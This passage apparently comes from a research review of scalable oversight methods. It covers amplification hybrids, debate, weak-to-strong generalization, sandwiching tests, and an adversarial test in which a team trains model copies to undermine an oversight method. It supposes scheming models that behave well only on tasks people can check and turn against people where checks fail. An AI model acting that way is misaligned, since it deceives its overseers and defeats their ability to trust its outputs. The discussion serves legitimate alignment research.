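Ansh proposes a hybrid built on amplification. A person splits up a task and gives the parts to a weaker model, and a stronger model trains on the combined answers. The researchers add random errors to those answers, hoping the stronger model learns something sounder than the behavior of this particular team of person and weaker model. Adding errors is strange from the point of view of amplification, where the model being trained should copy the team exactly.

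Ansh argues that, for models that aren't scheming, a sandwiching test is enough to compare such a hybrid with plain debate or a confidence loss. Each team can do whatever gets the best performance, with one restriction: if a weak model stands in for the human, it may train on some correct answers, but no other model may. Work on one approach should use the other as a baseline.

Research on debate and weak-to-strong generalization might have merged earlier but for a practical obstacle. Debate needs a judge that can follow an argument, while weak-to-strong generalization is most interesting when the supervisor is far weaker than the student. A GPT-2-level model can supply labels, but it can't make use of a debate. Lang and colleagues avoided GPT-2 models for this reason, which left a very small gap between their supervisor and student.

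Ansh also suggests training on hard subjects where people can check the answers, such as cryptography, and hoping that the result carries over to AI safety research. The model then has to generalize to a new subject, which may be easier than generalizing to a higher level of difficulty. Researchers could run sandwiching tests on those subjects with the model they intend to use.

A scheming model could notice which subjects people can check and behave well only on those. Ansh describes a harsher test for such models, in which one team trains copies of the model to undermine the method and a second team has to make the method work anyway. One commenter expected that some oversight methods would pass this test but that no generalization method would. The test may be unfair to methods that examine a model's internal state, because the first team could rearrange that state in ways that a scheming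 model probably couldn't.

### The leap of faith

Leike has a related objection to relying on generalization alone. On a task that nobody can evaluate, the developer has to take a "leap of faith on generalization". Success on tasks people can evaluate is some evidence that the model will generalize, but a superhuman model would probably be able to identify which tasks people can't check, and it would have the most reason to turn against people on those tasks.

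The problem remains even if the model has no such intentions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that developers can trust training on a substitute task only if they can predict how the model will generalize or can evaluate the real task. If they could evaluate the real task, they would have little need for the substitute. The review suggests using research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff, since these are hard to judge in advance but have known solutions.

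Leike would rather use weak-to-strong training where developers can benefit from it without having to take its results on faith. It could reduce the number of expensive, AI-assisted human judgments that oversight requires. A developer could also use it as a check by training the main chatbot by debate, training a separate copy on plain human labels with the best weak-to-strong method, and comparing their advice about the cough. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and a paediatrician can look at those cases first. The developer learns less when they agree, because both copies come from the same pretrained model and may share its mistakes.
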